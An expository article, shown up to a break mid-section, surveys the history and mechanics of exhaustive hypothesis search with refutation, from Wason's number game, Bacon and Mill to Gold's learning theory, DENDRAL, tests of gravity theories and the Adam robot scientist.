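# Exhaustive hypothesis search with refinement by refutation: how the method works and its record before large language models

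## What the method is and where it came from

In exhaustive hypothesis search with refinement by refutation, an investigator lists as many possible answers to a question as they can, tests them, discards those that fail, and uses each failure to decide what to try next. The idea goes back at least to Francis Bacon in 1620. Geologists, molecular biologists and mathematicians have since used versions of it. In 1976 it led to a computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map.

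### A hidden rule for three numbers

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised a guessing game that contains all the parts of the method on a small scale. The player learns that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and has to find the rule by proposing other triples. After each triple, an experimenter says only whether it fits. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reported how 29 psychology undergraduates played the game.

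Suppose a player starts with four candidate rules that 2, 4, 6 satisfies: consecutive even numbers; numbers rising by two; a number followed by its double and its triple; numbers rising by equal steps. The player proposes 3, 10, 17, and the experimenter answers that it fits. This eliminates the first three candidates, since two of the numbers are odd, the steps are seven, and 10 is not twice 3. The size of the step evidently does not matter, so the player considers that the steps may not need to be equal either and adds two wider rules to the list.

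| Candidate rule | 3, 10, 17 (fits) | 1, 4, 9 (fits) | 6, 4, 2 (does not fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive even numbers | refuted | | |
| Rising by two | refuted | | |
| A number, its double, its triple | refuted | | |
| Rising by equal steps | survives | refuted | |
| Any three different numbers | added afterwards | survives | refuted |
| Any three rising numbers | added afterwards | survives | survives |

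"Any three rising numbers" was the rule Wason had in mind.

The *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses that a search can consider. In this game, it contained four rules at the start and six after the player widened it. The *generator* is the procedure, human or mechanical, that produces candidates from the space. Here, a person produced them by asking what 2, 4 and 6 have in common. A *test* is an observation, experiment or calculation whose result could count against a candidate. A *refutation* is a result that could not occur, or would be extremely unlikely, if the hypothesis and its background assumptions were true. One background assumption in the game is that the experimenter answers correctly. The triple 3, 10, 17 is also a *counterexample*, a particular case in which a general claim is false.

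*Refinement* is a change to the hypotheses or the generator in response to what a refutation showed. A *survivor* is a hypothesis that no test has yet refuted. "Rising numbers" is a survivor, and "rising positive numbers" would be too, since no triple in the table distinguishes between them. The *generate-test-refute loop* is the whole cycle of proposing a hypothesis, testing it and using its failure to choose the next one.

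Most of Wason's 29 students did not play this way. Six announced the right rule at their first attempt. The way the rules nest misled most of the others. Consecutive even numbers rise by two, numbers that rise by two rise by equal steps, and numbers that rise by equal steps are in increasing order. A player who thinks the rule is steps of two and proposes only triples like 8, 10, 12 and 14, 16, 18 will always hear "yes". Only a triple that the player's rule excludes and the experimenter accepts can refute a rule that is too narrow. The six successful students proposed eight triples on average before announcing a rule, and most of these conflicted with some reason they had already written down. Those whose first announcement was wrong had proposed fewer than four on average, nearly all of which fit their own idea. Wason designed the game so that the habit of testing only triples that fit one's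 idea would lead to wrong answers, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how often that habit does harm elsewhere.

After the experimenter rejected an announced rule, the next triple still fitted that rule in more than half the cases. One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. When told this was wrong, she restated the same rule instead of refining it, announcing that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third. She gave up after 45 minutes.

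### Covering the space and learning from failure

The method combines two practices that can also be used separately. The first is *exhaustive search*, which tests every hypothesis in a space or rules it out by argument. A thief who tries all 1,000 codes on a three-dial lock is certain to open it, but each failure shows only that one more code is wrong. The second is learning from each failure, as the player who dropped the equal-steps rule did. That player could not have covered every hypothesis, because the possible rules for triples are endless.

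An older experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin, which Wason took as a starting point, suits both exhaustive search and refutation. Its 81 cards showed one, two or three figures, in one of three shapes and one of three colours, with one, two or three borders. If a rule may fix any of these four features or leave it free, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible rules. Suppose a card with two red circles and one border fits the rule. Each feature in the true rule must then either match this card or be free, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 rules. Suppose a card with three red squares and two borders also fits. It shares only its colour with the first card, so just two rules remain, "red" and "any card". A green card that does not fit refutes "any card", so three cards are enough to identify "red" among the 256 rules without testing them one at a time.

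In research on problem solving by computer, *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (Simon, Langley and Bradshaw, 1981) makes a similar distinction between *generate-and-test*, in which one process produces candidates and another checks them, and *heuristic search*, which makes new candidates by modifying those already tried. Generate-and-test applies to any problem in principle, but a generator that tries everything, or tries at random, will rarely reach a solution in a large space. Heuristic search can be much faster if failed candidates help show what to try next. But it can't guarantee that the candidates it skips contain no solution, and that guarantee is the reason for searching exhaustively.

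### Elimination from Bacon to Mill

Bacon, an English statesman and philosopher, objected to induction "by simple enumeration", which only collects cases that agree with a generalisation. His alternative began with tables. To find the "form" of heat, roughly the underlying nature that makes hot things hot, he listed cases in which heat is present, similar cases in which it is absent, and cases in which it varies in degree. The first table was broad enough to include the burning sensation of intense cold.

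In *The new Organon* (1620), Bacon used the tables to rule out candidates for the nature of heat, and he listed fourteen exclusions. The sun's rays are hot, so heat does not belong to the nature of the earthly elements. Underground fires are hot, so heat does not belong to the nature of the heavenly bodies either. Red-hot iron warms other things without losing weight, so heat is not a substance that passes from one body to another. Boiling water is hot but gives off no light, and moonlight does not warm, so heat is not light. Bacon considered a single contrary case enough to exclude a candidate, and he repeated some exclusions only for clarity.

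Single cases can mislead, though. Bacon rejected expansion of the whole body partly because red-hot iron keeps the same visible size. Iron does expand at red heat, but only by about one per cent in length, which is hard to see by eye. Bacon also admitted that his list of candidate natures was incomplete and meant only as an example, yet he expected the procedure to end in secure knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the steps that led Bacon's investigator to a conclusion were also supposed to prove it.

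John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher, gave elimination a more exact form in *A System of Logic* (1843). His method of agreement is to look for the only circumstance that all cases of a phenomenon share. If people with a certain disease had very different lives and diets, but all went without fresh fruit and vegetables, that lack is the cause. His method of difference is to compare a case where the phenomenon occurs with an otherwise identical case where it does not. If two pieces of iron are heated and hammered alike, but only one is dipped in water and it comes out harder, the dipping is at least part of the cause.

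Neither argument is valid as it stands. The encyclopedia article *Mill's Methods of Induction* supplies the missing premise that there is a cause and that it lies within some limited range of candidates. For example, suppose exactly one of five candidates, A to E, is necessary and sufficient for a disease. If one patient with the disease lacks B and E, and another lacks C and D, the cause must be A, the only candidate present in both. But if either of two causes may produce the disease, "B or C" fits as well, because the first patient had C and the second had B. The same observations no longer decide the question because the hypothesis space is larger.

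Supporting a hypothesis by ruling out its rivals is called *eliminative induction*. Bayesian updating is closely related, but it shifts probability among hypotheses instead of eliminating them. McCoy (2021), in *Meta-Empirical Support for Eliminative Reasoning*, divides eliminative induction into two steps, setting out a space of possible hypotheses and then using evidence to eliminate some of them. The philosopher John Norton has reconstructed Einstein's route to general relativity in this way. The space consists of equations that tie gravitation to matter and energy in a certain proportion. Einstein required that the equations hold in every coordinate system, reduce to Newton's theory in the appropriate limit, and conserve energy and momentum, and one equation meets all these requirements. The reasoning is sound if the space included the true equation, but McCoy objects that defenders of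 eliminative reasoning have never properly justified that assumption. The evidence used to eliminate hypotheses does not by itself show that the true one was among those considered.

### Many hypotheses, and hard tests for each

The American geologist Thomas Chamberlin had a different reason for listing hypotheses. He worried that investigators grow attached to their own ideas. In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), he described how a hasty explanation turns into a "ruling theory", whose author notices the facts that agree with it and neglects the rest. A single working hypothesis easily becomes a ruling theory too. His remedy was to consider "every rational explanation" and develop them all together, so that none becomes a favourite.

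Chamberlin thought that three proposed explanations for the basins of the Great Lakes were each partly right: old river valleys, digging by glaciers, and a downward bend in the earth's crust. He thought the real problem was to measure how much each had contributed. Eliminating two of the three would have been a mistake, because elimination works only on hypotheses that exclude one another.

Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science, made refutation central to his account of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959) and later writings, he described science as a sequence of conjectures and attempts to refute them, which excludes any theory that no possible observation could contradict. Eliminative induction concludes that the last remaining hypothesis is true, so its list of hypotheses must include the true one. Popper did not require a complete list,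 because he held that a theory that has survived every test is still a conjecture and may be replaced by a better one. That made his account easier to apply to open-ended science, but it gave up the positive conclusion that Bacon and Mill wanted. It also gave no rules for turning a refutation into the next conjecture, a gap that Imre Lakatos later tried to fill for mathematics.

The American biophysicist John Platt combined these ideas into a working routine in *Strong Inference* (Platt, 1964). He told scientists to devise alternative hypotheses, design an experiment in which every possible outcome would exclude at least one of them, carry it out cleanly, and repeat the procedure with finer hypotheses about whatever remained. The steps form a tree, and the result of each experiment determines which branch to follow. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA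 has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and found that they separate. Platt also quoted the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a meeting in 1958 that there were only about five ways in which proteins could be synthesised, not fifty, and that a few experiments would distinguish them.

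Platt claimed that no method of exploring the unknown is faster than strong inference, and credited it with the rapid progress of molecular biology and particle physics. His evidence was a series of successes from fields he had chosen because they were successful. He did not count projects that used the method and failed, or discoveries made without it. *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, a later assessment, describes a substantial following in fields from ecology to psychology, along with severe criticism of Platt's history and his idealised picture of the fields he held up as models. The method has held up better as advice on organising research than as an explanation of why some sciences move quickly.

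### Whether discovery can have a logic

These writers all explain how to eliminate hypotheses, but they disagree about whether anything systematic can be said about finding them. Bacon treated finding and proving a hypothesis as one process. By 1840 the English philosopher William Whewell had separated the two. He held that a discovery begins with a "happy thought" that no rule can produce, and that the work of developing and verifying it comes afterwards. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, introduced the standard terms for this distinction. The *context of discovery* is how someone arrives at an idea, and the *context of justification* is the reasons that support it.

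Popper used this distinction to deny that there is a logic of discovery, although the English title of his book is *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. He thought that how a person comes up with a new idea, such as a theory or a musical theme, is a question for psychology. Logic applies once the idea exists and one can ask whether it is consistent, whether it is testable, and what follows from it. This view rests on the point that a hypothesis normally goes beyond the data and so cannot be deduced from them. For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of science agreed and left discovery to other disciplines.

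Herbert Simon, an American economist and computer scientist, disagreed from the 1960s on. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, he argued that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving and needs no theory of its own. Solving a problem, in his account, means searching a space of possible states, using operations that turn one state into another and rules of thumb that favour some moves over others. If some rules find solutions with less search than others, one can recommend those rules. Such recommendations form a normative theory of discovery, which is a logic of discovery in a broad sense.

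Simon's group had programs as evidence. One of them, BACON, looked for regularities in tables of numbers, using rules such as these: if two quantities rise together, try their ratio; if one rises while the other falls, try their product; if a quantity is constant, report a law. For example, a table might list each planet's distance from the Sun, D, and the time it takes to go round, P, with the Earth's values set to 1. Mercury has D = 0.387 and P = 0.241, and Jupiter has D = 5.20 and P = 11.86. Distance and period rise together, so the first formula to try is D/P, which is 1.61 for Mercury, 1 for the Earth and 0.44 for Jupiter. This falls as D rises, so the next is their product, D²/P: 0.62, 1 and 2.28. D²/P rises while D/P falls, so the next is the product of those two, D³/P², which is 1.00 for all three planets. This is Kepler's third law. The search tried only three formulas out of an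 unlimited number, and the way each one failed determined which to try next.

Simon, in *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* (1995), reported that four of fourteen college students also found Kepler's law when given the figures without being told what they represented. But the students and BACON both started with the right two quantities and a request for a formula, whereas Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records this objection, that BACON could not determine which data were relevant or what form of law to look for. It adds that in real science somebody must usually define the search space before any rule for searching it can apply.

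Popper and Simon disagreed less than it first appears. Popper denied that any procedure could be relied on to yield new ideas, and Simon did not claim to have one. He called science "a gambling game" and offered a theory of how scientists can improve their chances. He did establish that the next hypothesis can be chosen for reasons, and that those reasons can be good or bad, which is all that refinement by refutation requires. The harder part of Popper's challenge concerns the hypothesis space itself, because every rule in BACON operated on quantities and operations that its programmers had already chosen.

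## Setting out the hypotheses and covering them all

An exhaustive search needs a generator that produces every hypothesis in the chosen space, since any it omits could be the true one. Preferably, it produces each hypothesis only once, because repeats waste tests.

### Going down a list

The simplest procedure is *identification by enumeration*, which the mathematician E. Mark Gold analysed in 1967 in a theory of how a learner could acquire a language from examples. The learner puts the hypotheses in a fixed order and holds the first one that agrees with all the data so far. When new data refute it, the learner moves down the list to the next one that agrees with all the data.

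Suppose the task is to find which whole numbers fit a hidden rule. The list of hypotheses begins with "every number fits" and continues with "every number except 1", "every number except 2" and so on. The learner asks about 5, 1 and 9, hears "yes" each time, and keeps the first hypothesis. Then 3 turns out not to fit. The learner rejects "every number except 1" and "every number except 2", which both include 3, and stops at "every number except 3".

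This procedure always settles on a correct hypothesis if the list contains one and the data eventually refute every wrong one. Suppose the first correct hypothesis is number *k* on the list. The *k* − 1 hypotheses before it are all wrong, so the data eventually refute each of them. Since there are finitely many, the learner reaches number *k* in finite time. Correct data never contradict that hypothesis, so the learner keeps it from then on.

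Gold called this *identification in the limit*. The learner can succeed without ever knowing it. If every number fits, the learner in the example is right from the start, but there are always untested numbers, any of which could be an exception. The proof shows that the refutations eventually stop, but it gives no way to recognise when they have, because a long run without a refutation doesn't rule out another. To announce a final answer, the learner would need extra information, such as a guarantee that any exception is below 100.

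The proof also needs data without errors, because a single wrong answer can refute the correct hypothesis, and the learner will never come back to it. And the data must be sufficient to refute every wrong hypothesis. Kawasaki, Shinohara and Arikawa (1990) include this condition in their definition of the problem in *Model Inference Using Bidirectional Refinements*.

Gold showed that this last condition can fail when the learner sees only examples that fit. Suppose the possible answers are the sets {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, together with the set of all positive whole numbers. Wherever "all numbers" stands on the list, some finite sets come after it. The learner will never reach those sets, because no example that fits can refute "all numbers". No other method can learn all these sets either. An opponent can repeat the number 1 until the learner guesses {1}, then give 2 until the learner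 guesses {1, 2}, and so on. A learner that can identify every finite set will keep changing its guess forever and never settle on "all numbers", even though the examples together cover them all. The difficulty disappears if the learner is also told which numbers do not fit, because one such number refutes "all numbers".

According to Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), Gold's definition was a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant then introduced a model in which the learner must probably be close to right after a limited amount of data. Gold's proof sets no such limit, and *k* can be enormous. If the hypotheses are computer programs listed in order of length, a program of 100 binary digits comes after about 10³⁰ shorter strings. For this reason, Kawasaki and colleagues regard plain enumeration as the most naive method.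 They build on the work of Ehud Shapiro, who modified the refuted hypothesis instead of taking the next one on the list.

### Listing every molecule with a given formula

Chemists often know which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are connected. Four carbon atoms and ten hydrogen atoms, for example, can form either a straight chain or a branched one. These alternatives are called *isomers*. DENDRAL, a project begun at Stanford University in 1965, produced programs that list the isomers and use measurements to choose among them. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg had suggested the problem to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum. Lederberg was working on NASA's plans to look for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth contained.

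The measurements came mainly from a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules apart with a beam of electrons and records each fragment's mass and how common it is. This record is called a *mass spectrum*.

Lederberg's generator avoided repetitions by building each molecule outwards from its centre. Suppose five carbon atoms are joined by single bonds, without rings. Hydrogen atoms fill the remaining bonds, so the program can ignore them at first. A chain of five can be drawn starting from the end, the second atom or the middle, and a program that counted each of these as a new molecule would count the chain three times. But every such molecule has exactly one central carbon from which no branch contains more than two of the other four. A carbon atom has four bonds, so those four atoms can form branches of sizes 2 and 2, of sizes 2, 1 and 1, or of sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1. Each of these gives one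 isomer, so the program finds all three without repeating any. Molecules with an even number of carbon atoms may have a central bond instead of a central atom, but the same idea applies. Rings were much harder, because a symmetrical ring looks the same from many starting points, and the project needed a new algorithm for them.

The number of isomers grows quickly. Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, in *On Generality and Problem Solving*, give these counts for molecules without rings or double bonds:

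| Carbon atoms | Only carbon and hydrogen | With one oxygen atom | With one nitrogen atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 39 |
| 8 | 18 | 171 | 211 |
| 10 | 75 | 989 | 1,238 |

With one nitrogen atom and twenty carbon atoms, there are 14,715,813 possible arrangements. This kind of growth, in which each new part multiplies the number of arrangements, is called *combinatorial*.

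*DENDRAL* (Sutherland, 1967) describes an early version of the program, which generated all the isomers and then filtered out those containing chemically impossible groups. This works for small molecules, but for larger ones the generator produces too many candidates to test each one. The team therefore added a planning stage that used the spectrum to exclude whole families of isomers before the program generated any of their members.

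A simple rule of this kind concerns a group of two carbon, three hydrogen and two oxygen atoms, which has a mass of 2 × 12 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 16 = 59. If the spectrum has no peak at mass 59, the program can skip every molecule containing this group. The rule assumes that the group would break off and appear in the spectrum, which is roughly true of amino acids but not of many other compounds.

The rules for ketones show how a spectrum can exclude possible structures. A ketone contains a carbon atom with a double bond to an oxygen atom, and it tends to break on either side of this carbon–oxygen group, which has a mass of 28. Each break can leave a fragment that includes the group, so the masses of the two fragments add up to the mass of the whole molecule plus 28. For example, 3-octanone has a mass of 128, and its spectrum has peaks at 57 and 99, which add up to 156. Subtracting 28 from each peak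 gives masses of 29 and 71 for the parts on either side of the group, which correspond to two and five carbon atoms. This excludes every ketone with the group in another position. With further rules, the program generated only 4 of the 698 possible structures.

The planner recorded its conclusions in two lists, Goodlist for groups that the molecule might contain and Badlist for groups that it could not (Buchanan, Sutherland and Feigenbaum, 1969, *Toward an Understanding of Information Processes of Scientific Inference*). For amines, a family of nitrogen compounds, the program started with all 31 possible forms of the part around the nitrogen atom and struck off each one that conflicted with the data. It could also use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), a separate measurement that can show how many *methyl groups* a molecule has. A methyl group is a carbon atom with three hydrogen atoms attached,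 and every carbon chain ends in one.

| Compound | All structures with the formula | Chemically plausible | Left after the mass spectrum | Left after NMR as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threonine | 1,758 | 238 | 2 | – |
| Leucine | about 10,000 | 3,275 | 288 | – |
| 3-octanone | 698 | 698 | 4 | – |
| Bis-2-ethylhexylamine | 321,988 | 321,988 | 2,340 | 24 |
| N,N-dimethyl-n-octadecylamine | 14,715,813 | 14,715,813 | 1,284,792 | 1 |

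These figures also come from Feigenbaum and colleagues. The last row, where the count falls from over a million structures to one, is an easy case. The molecule has only one methyl group besides the two on its nitrogen atom, so its carbon chain cannot branch, and an unbranched chain can be arranged in only one way. Many of the amines in the trials were unbranched. NMR left 24 candidates for bis-2-ethylhexylamine, which is branched. Buchs, Delfino and colleagues ran the program on 91 amine spectra in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Interpretation of Low-Resolution Mass Spectra*, and the correct structure was still always among the candidates.

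Where the planner left several structures, another program tested them. It used rules about which bonds break to predict each candidate's spectrum, then compared this with the real one. It discarded candidates whose predictions conflicted with the data and ranked the rest. For leucine, it discarded 277 of the 288 candidates and ranked the correct one joint second. For threonine, it ranked the correct one first. The team also tried using this program to reject half-built molecules, but that failed because the predictions took too long and were most reliable about the ends of a molecule, whereas the generator started at the centre.

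Buchanan and colleagues reported a small comparison on ketones in which the program solved one problem that a postdoctoral chemist got wrong. On another, the program missed the correct structure, which the chemist had included in a pair of candidates. An exhaustive generator can miss the right answer in this way whenever a constraint wrongly excludes it. The rules in one published version excluded the correct structures of two ketones, 4-nonanone and 2-methyloctan-3-one, so the team had to change the rules.

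An advantage of the design is that a chemist can inspect the stated reason for each exclusion. Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues (1993) report in *DENDRAL* that the programs could also check human work. In an informal study of about a dozen published papers, DENDRAL often found other structures that satisfied all the constraints the chemists had listed. Further experiments confirmed the chemists' answer in all but one case, so their conclusions were usually right even though the published constraints were often too weak to establish them. Few chemists adopted the programs. Lindsay and colleagues thought the programs made an important difference only when they left between about a dozen and a hundred candidates. With only a handful, an expert could usually manage without help, and with a thousand, the problem was still almost unsolved.

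### A continuous space of theories of gravity

Many scientific hypotheses contain a number that can take any value, so no list can include every possibility. A search can still cover them all if each test rules out a whole range of values.

Physicists have done this for theories of gravity. In general relativity, matter curves space and time, and freely falling bodies follow the straightest available paths. Rival *metric theories* keep the rule about paths but have different equations for the curvature. In the Solar System, gravity is weak and the planets move much more slowly than light, so all these theories predict Newton's results with small corrections. Around 1970, the physicists Kenneth Nordtvedt and Clifford Will showed that, for a large class of metric theories, the corrections have the same mathematical form and differ only in the values of ten numbers. This scheme, the *parametrised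 post-Newtonian framework*, gives each theory a position in a ten-dimensional space.

Two especially important numbers are γ (gamma), which measures how much a given mass curves space, and β (beta), which measures how far the gravity of several masses together departs from the sum of their separate effects. Both equal 1 in general relativity, and the other eight equal 0. Those eight describe effects such as gravity that depends on how fast the Solar System moves through the universe.

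Light that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 × (1 + γ)/2 arcseconds. Mercury's closest point to the Sun shifts by about 43 × (2 + 2γ − β)/3 arcseconds per century, not counting the effects of the other planets. A theory with γ = 1.3 and β = 1.6 gives the same 43 for Mercury as general relativity, because (2 + 2.6 − 1.6)/3 = 1. Mercury's orbit therefore cannot refute it, but observations of light can, because it predicts a bending of 2.01 arcseconds instead of 1.75. On a graph of γ against β, Mercury's orbit excludes every theory outside a narrow diagonal strip, and the bending of light excludes every theory outside a narrow band of γ. Only theories in the small area where the two overlap remain.

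Modern measurements have made this area tiny. In 2003, Bruno Bertotti, Luciano Iess and Paolo Tortora reported that γ − 1 = (2.1 ± 2.3) × 10⁻⁵, using radio signals that passed near the Sun on their way to and from the Cassini spacecraft. In 2017, Ryan Park and colleagues reported that β − 1 = (−2.7 ± 3.9) × 10⁻⁵, after tracking the MESSENGER spacecraft in orbit around Mercury. γ and β are therefore both within about one part in ten thousand of Einstein's values.

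A single measurement of this kind can eliminate infinitely many theories. In 1961 Carl Brans and Robert Dicke proposed a family of theories in which an extra field contributes to gravity. The larger the constant ω (omega), the weaker the field's contribution. In these theories, β = 1 and γ = (1 + ω)/(2 + ω). If ω is 6, γ is 0.875, far outside the limits. The Cassini result excludes every positive ω up to about 40,000, but it cannot exclude them all, because γ approaches 1 as ω grows.

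John Earman, an American philosopher of science, used the search for rivals to general relativity as his main example of eliminative induction in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He argued that physicists had mapped the space of possible theories and ruled out large regions of it at once. This was his reply to the long-standing objection that ruling out hypotheses one at a time achieves nothing, because there are always infinitely many. He counted ruling out whole regions as progress even if more than one theory remained.

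How much progress the framework allows depends on which theories it leaves out. It covers only metric theories, a restriction well supported by experiments that compare how different materials fall. It describes only weak gravity, so it cannot distinguish theories that agree in the Solar System but differ near a neutron star. It also omits many theories in which the particle that carries gravity has a small mass, because gravity in these theories fades faster with distance than Newton's law allows, and the framework's ten fixed numbers cannot describe that.

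In *Underconsideration in Space-time and Particle Physics*, Pitts (2017) argues that this last omission is serious. He notes that massive theories are missing from the surveys of gravitational theories that Kip Thorne, David Lee and their colleagues made in the early 1970s. Particle physicists classify possible fields by mass and spin, so a massive version of gravity is an obvious candidate for them. But most of them dismissed it too, because of a supposed proof that every such theory fails. A 1972 paper contained an exception, which other physicists overlooked until they rediscovered it in 2010. Each group could have used the other's classification to find a gap in its own.

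### Choosing the order and the size of the space

A search that goes through a finite list to the end can use any order, though a good order may lead to the answer sooner. On an infinite list, a bad order can keep the search from ever reaching the answer. For example, someone who tests every straight line with whole-number coefficients before trying any parabola will never get to the parabolas. To avoid this, every hypothesis needs a finite position on the list. Ordering formulas by length achieves this, because a finite set of symbols yields only finitely many formulas of each length.

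Ordering by length is also a way of putting simple hypotheses first. That makes sense if simple hypotheses are easier to test or more likely to be true, but people can disagree about which hypothesis is simpler. Pitts gives an example from electromagnetism. If particles of light have a small mass, the equations need an additional term, so the standard theory is simpler by that measure. But the standard equations contain quantities that one can change without affecting anything observable. The additional term removes this freedom, which makes the massive theory simpler in another way.

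The most plausible hypothesis may also not be the quickest to test. Suppose a machine has broken down, and an engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the motor is at fault and a 30 per cent chance that it is the wiring. Checking the motor takes ten hours and checking the wiring takes one. If the engineer starts with the motor, the search will take 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 10.4 hours on average, since the wiring needs checking only if the motor is sound. Starting with the wiring takes an average of 1 + 0.7 × 10 = 8 hours. It is better here to divide each probability by the time the test takes and start with the highest result. But the probabilities may only reflect the investigator's attachment to a favourite idea, which Chamberlin saw as the danger of working with a single hypothesis. A poor guess about plausibility only delays a search that runs to the end, but if the search stops early,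 the hypotheses that seemed unlikely may never be tested.

A wider hypothesis space is more likely to include the truth but takes longer to search. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that DENDRAL's specialised rules for amines were up to 30,000 times faster than its most general methods. They kept the general methods for families of compounds that had no special rules.

A hypothesis space can be too wide to be useful, even with unlimited computing power. Suppose that in the card experiment of Bruner, Goodnow and Austin any collection of the 81 cards could count as a rule. There would be 2⁸¹ rules, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴, instead of 256. A computer that checked a million a second would need about 77 billion years. Worse, each answer would give information about only one card. After 80 cards, two rules would still agree with every answer, one that includes the last card and one that does not,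 and the answers would not favour either. In the space of 256 rules, three cards were enough to classify the other 78, provided that the true rule was one of the 256.

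## Choosing tests and deciding that a hypothesis is refuted

Three cards were enough to find one rule among 256 because each card removed at least half of the remaining rules. The number of tests a search needs depends on how each test divides the surviving hypotheses. A search that needs few tests still fails if one of them removes the true hypothesis by mistake.

### Dividing the survivors

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true. If 500 of them predict "yes" in a test and 500 predict "no", the test removes 500 whatever the result. If 10 predict "yes" and 990 predict "no", the test has a 1 in 100 chance of removing 990 and otherwise removes only 10, so it removes about 20 on average. An even split removes the most hypotheses both in the worst case and on average.

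Repeated halving takes 20 yes-or-no tests to reduce a million hypotheses to one, and no method is guaranteed to do it with fewer such tests. Nineteen answers can form only 2¹⁹ = 524,288 different sequences, so some of the million hypotheses must predict the same sequence, and the tests cannot tell those apart. Twenty answers can form 1,048,576 sequences, enough for each hypothesis to predict a different one. Fewer tests could be enough if each has more possible results. A balance can tip left, tip right or stay level, so 13 weighings could be enough, since 3¹³ is about 1.6 million.

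In Wason's game, five of the six candidate rules in the table predict that 8, 10, 12 fits, so the answer "yes" removes only one rule. The triple 3, 10, 17 divides the six rules evenly, so either answer removes three. This is also why Platt wanted experiments in which every outcome would exclude something.

When some hypotheses are more probable than others, choosing tests that split the total probability evenly keeps the average number of tests low. If one hypothesis out of 1,000 has a probability of 50 per cent, testing that one alone first ends the search half the time. Otherwise 999 remain, and the worst case is 11 tests instead of the 10 needed when each test halves the number of hypotheses.

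The price of each test can change which one to run first. Suppose a water sample contains one of eight equally likely pollutants, and a £10 test can detect any single one of them. Testing for them one at a time takes 4.375 tests on average, or £43.75. A broader test could show whether the pollutant is among a particular four. Finding it among the remaining four with single tests would then cost £22.50 on average. The broader test saves £21.25 in single tests, so it is worth buying only if it costs less than that. With 1,000 possible pollutants, a test that halved the list would save about 250 single tests, or £2,500. Expensive tests that split the list evenly are therefore most valuable early in a search, when the list is longest.

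### Robots that chose their own experiments

A group led by Ross King at the University of Wales, Aberystwyth, built a laboratory robot that made this kind of calculation. *The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes how the robot worked out which yeast genes code for which enzymes, proteins that each speed up a particular chemical reaction. The robot studied the reactions by which yeast makes three amino acids, phenylalanine, tyrosine and tryptophan, using strains that each lacked one gene.

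The robot's program contained a logical model of these reactions. A strain should grow if the model contains a route from the supplied nutrients to all three amino acids. When a strain failed to grow, the program worked backwards to find the reactions whose loss would explain the failure. Each hypothesis was that the missing gene makes the enzyme for one of these reactions.

For example, yeast turns a substance called chorismate into prephenate to make phenylalanine and tyrosine, and into anthranilate to make tryptophan. Adding tryptophan will restore growth if the missing gene makes the enzyme for the anthranilate reaction, but not if it makes the enzyme for the prephenate reaction, so one experiment can separate these two hypotheses.

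In general, finding the cheapest complete series of experiments takes too much computing, so the program used an estimate. For each experiment, it added the price to the expected cost of finishing the search. It estimated that cost from the average price of the other experiments and the approximate number still needed after each possible result, weighted by the probability of that result.

Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and the other experiments cost £15 on average. A £20 experiment that splits the hypotheses two and two leaves one more experiment, for a total of £35. A £5 experiment that separates one hypothesis from the other three ends the search a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves about two more experiments. Its expected total is £5 + ¾ × 2 × £15 = £27.50, so the program would choose it. If the even split cost only £10, its total would be £25 and the program would choose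 that instead.

The strategy cost about a third as much as always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as choosing at random, according to *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004). It also did as well as the best people who tried the task. But the robot was rediscovering known facts in a model of about ten reactions, and a technician had to move the plates of yeast in and out of the incubators.

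Its fully automatic successor, Adam, looked for new facts in a model with about 1,200 genes, which was too large for the slow logical method of forming hypotheses. The *Supporting Online Material* for Adam's results, which the group published in 2009, describes the replacement. Adam listed reactions for which nobody had identified the yeast gene and kept those that yeast seemed to need for normal growth. It then found genes for the same kind of enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for genes with similar sequences. One rat gene, for instance, led to three yeast candidates for an enzyme involved in making the amino acid lysine. This method was fast but not exhaustive, because it could never propose a yeast gene that resembled none of the known genes for that kind of enzyme.

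Adam repeated its predecessor's experiments with slightly better results. In the search for new gene functions, though, it chose nutrients within two reactions of the missing enzyme. It then compared how much each nutrient changed the growth of normal yeast and of yeast without the candidate gene, repeating each combination 24 times.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. For 18 of them, it found a difference in growth that chance would produce less than 5 per cent of the time. Twelve of these 18 hypotheses had no previous evidence, five already had good support in published work that was missing from Adam's database, and one was probably wrong. The researchers then purified the proteins made by the three lysine candidates and measured the reaction directly, which supported all three. Only two of those three were among the twelve without previous evidence, so the evidence for the other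 ten was still indirect.

### Refuting a whole class at once

Adam's experiments tested hypotheses one at a time, but an argument can sometimes eliminate more hypotheses than any machine could list. The biologist Sydney Brenner found such an argument in the 1950s, when nobody knew how DNA specifies proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids of 20 kinds, and DNA is a chain of four kinds of letter, A, C, G and T. Pairs of letters give only 16 combinations, so biologists considered triplets, which give 64.

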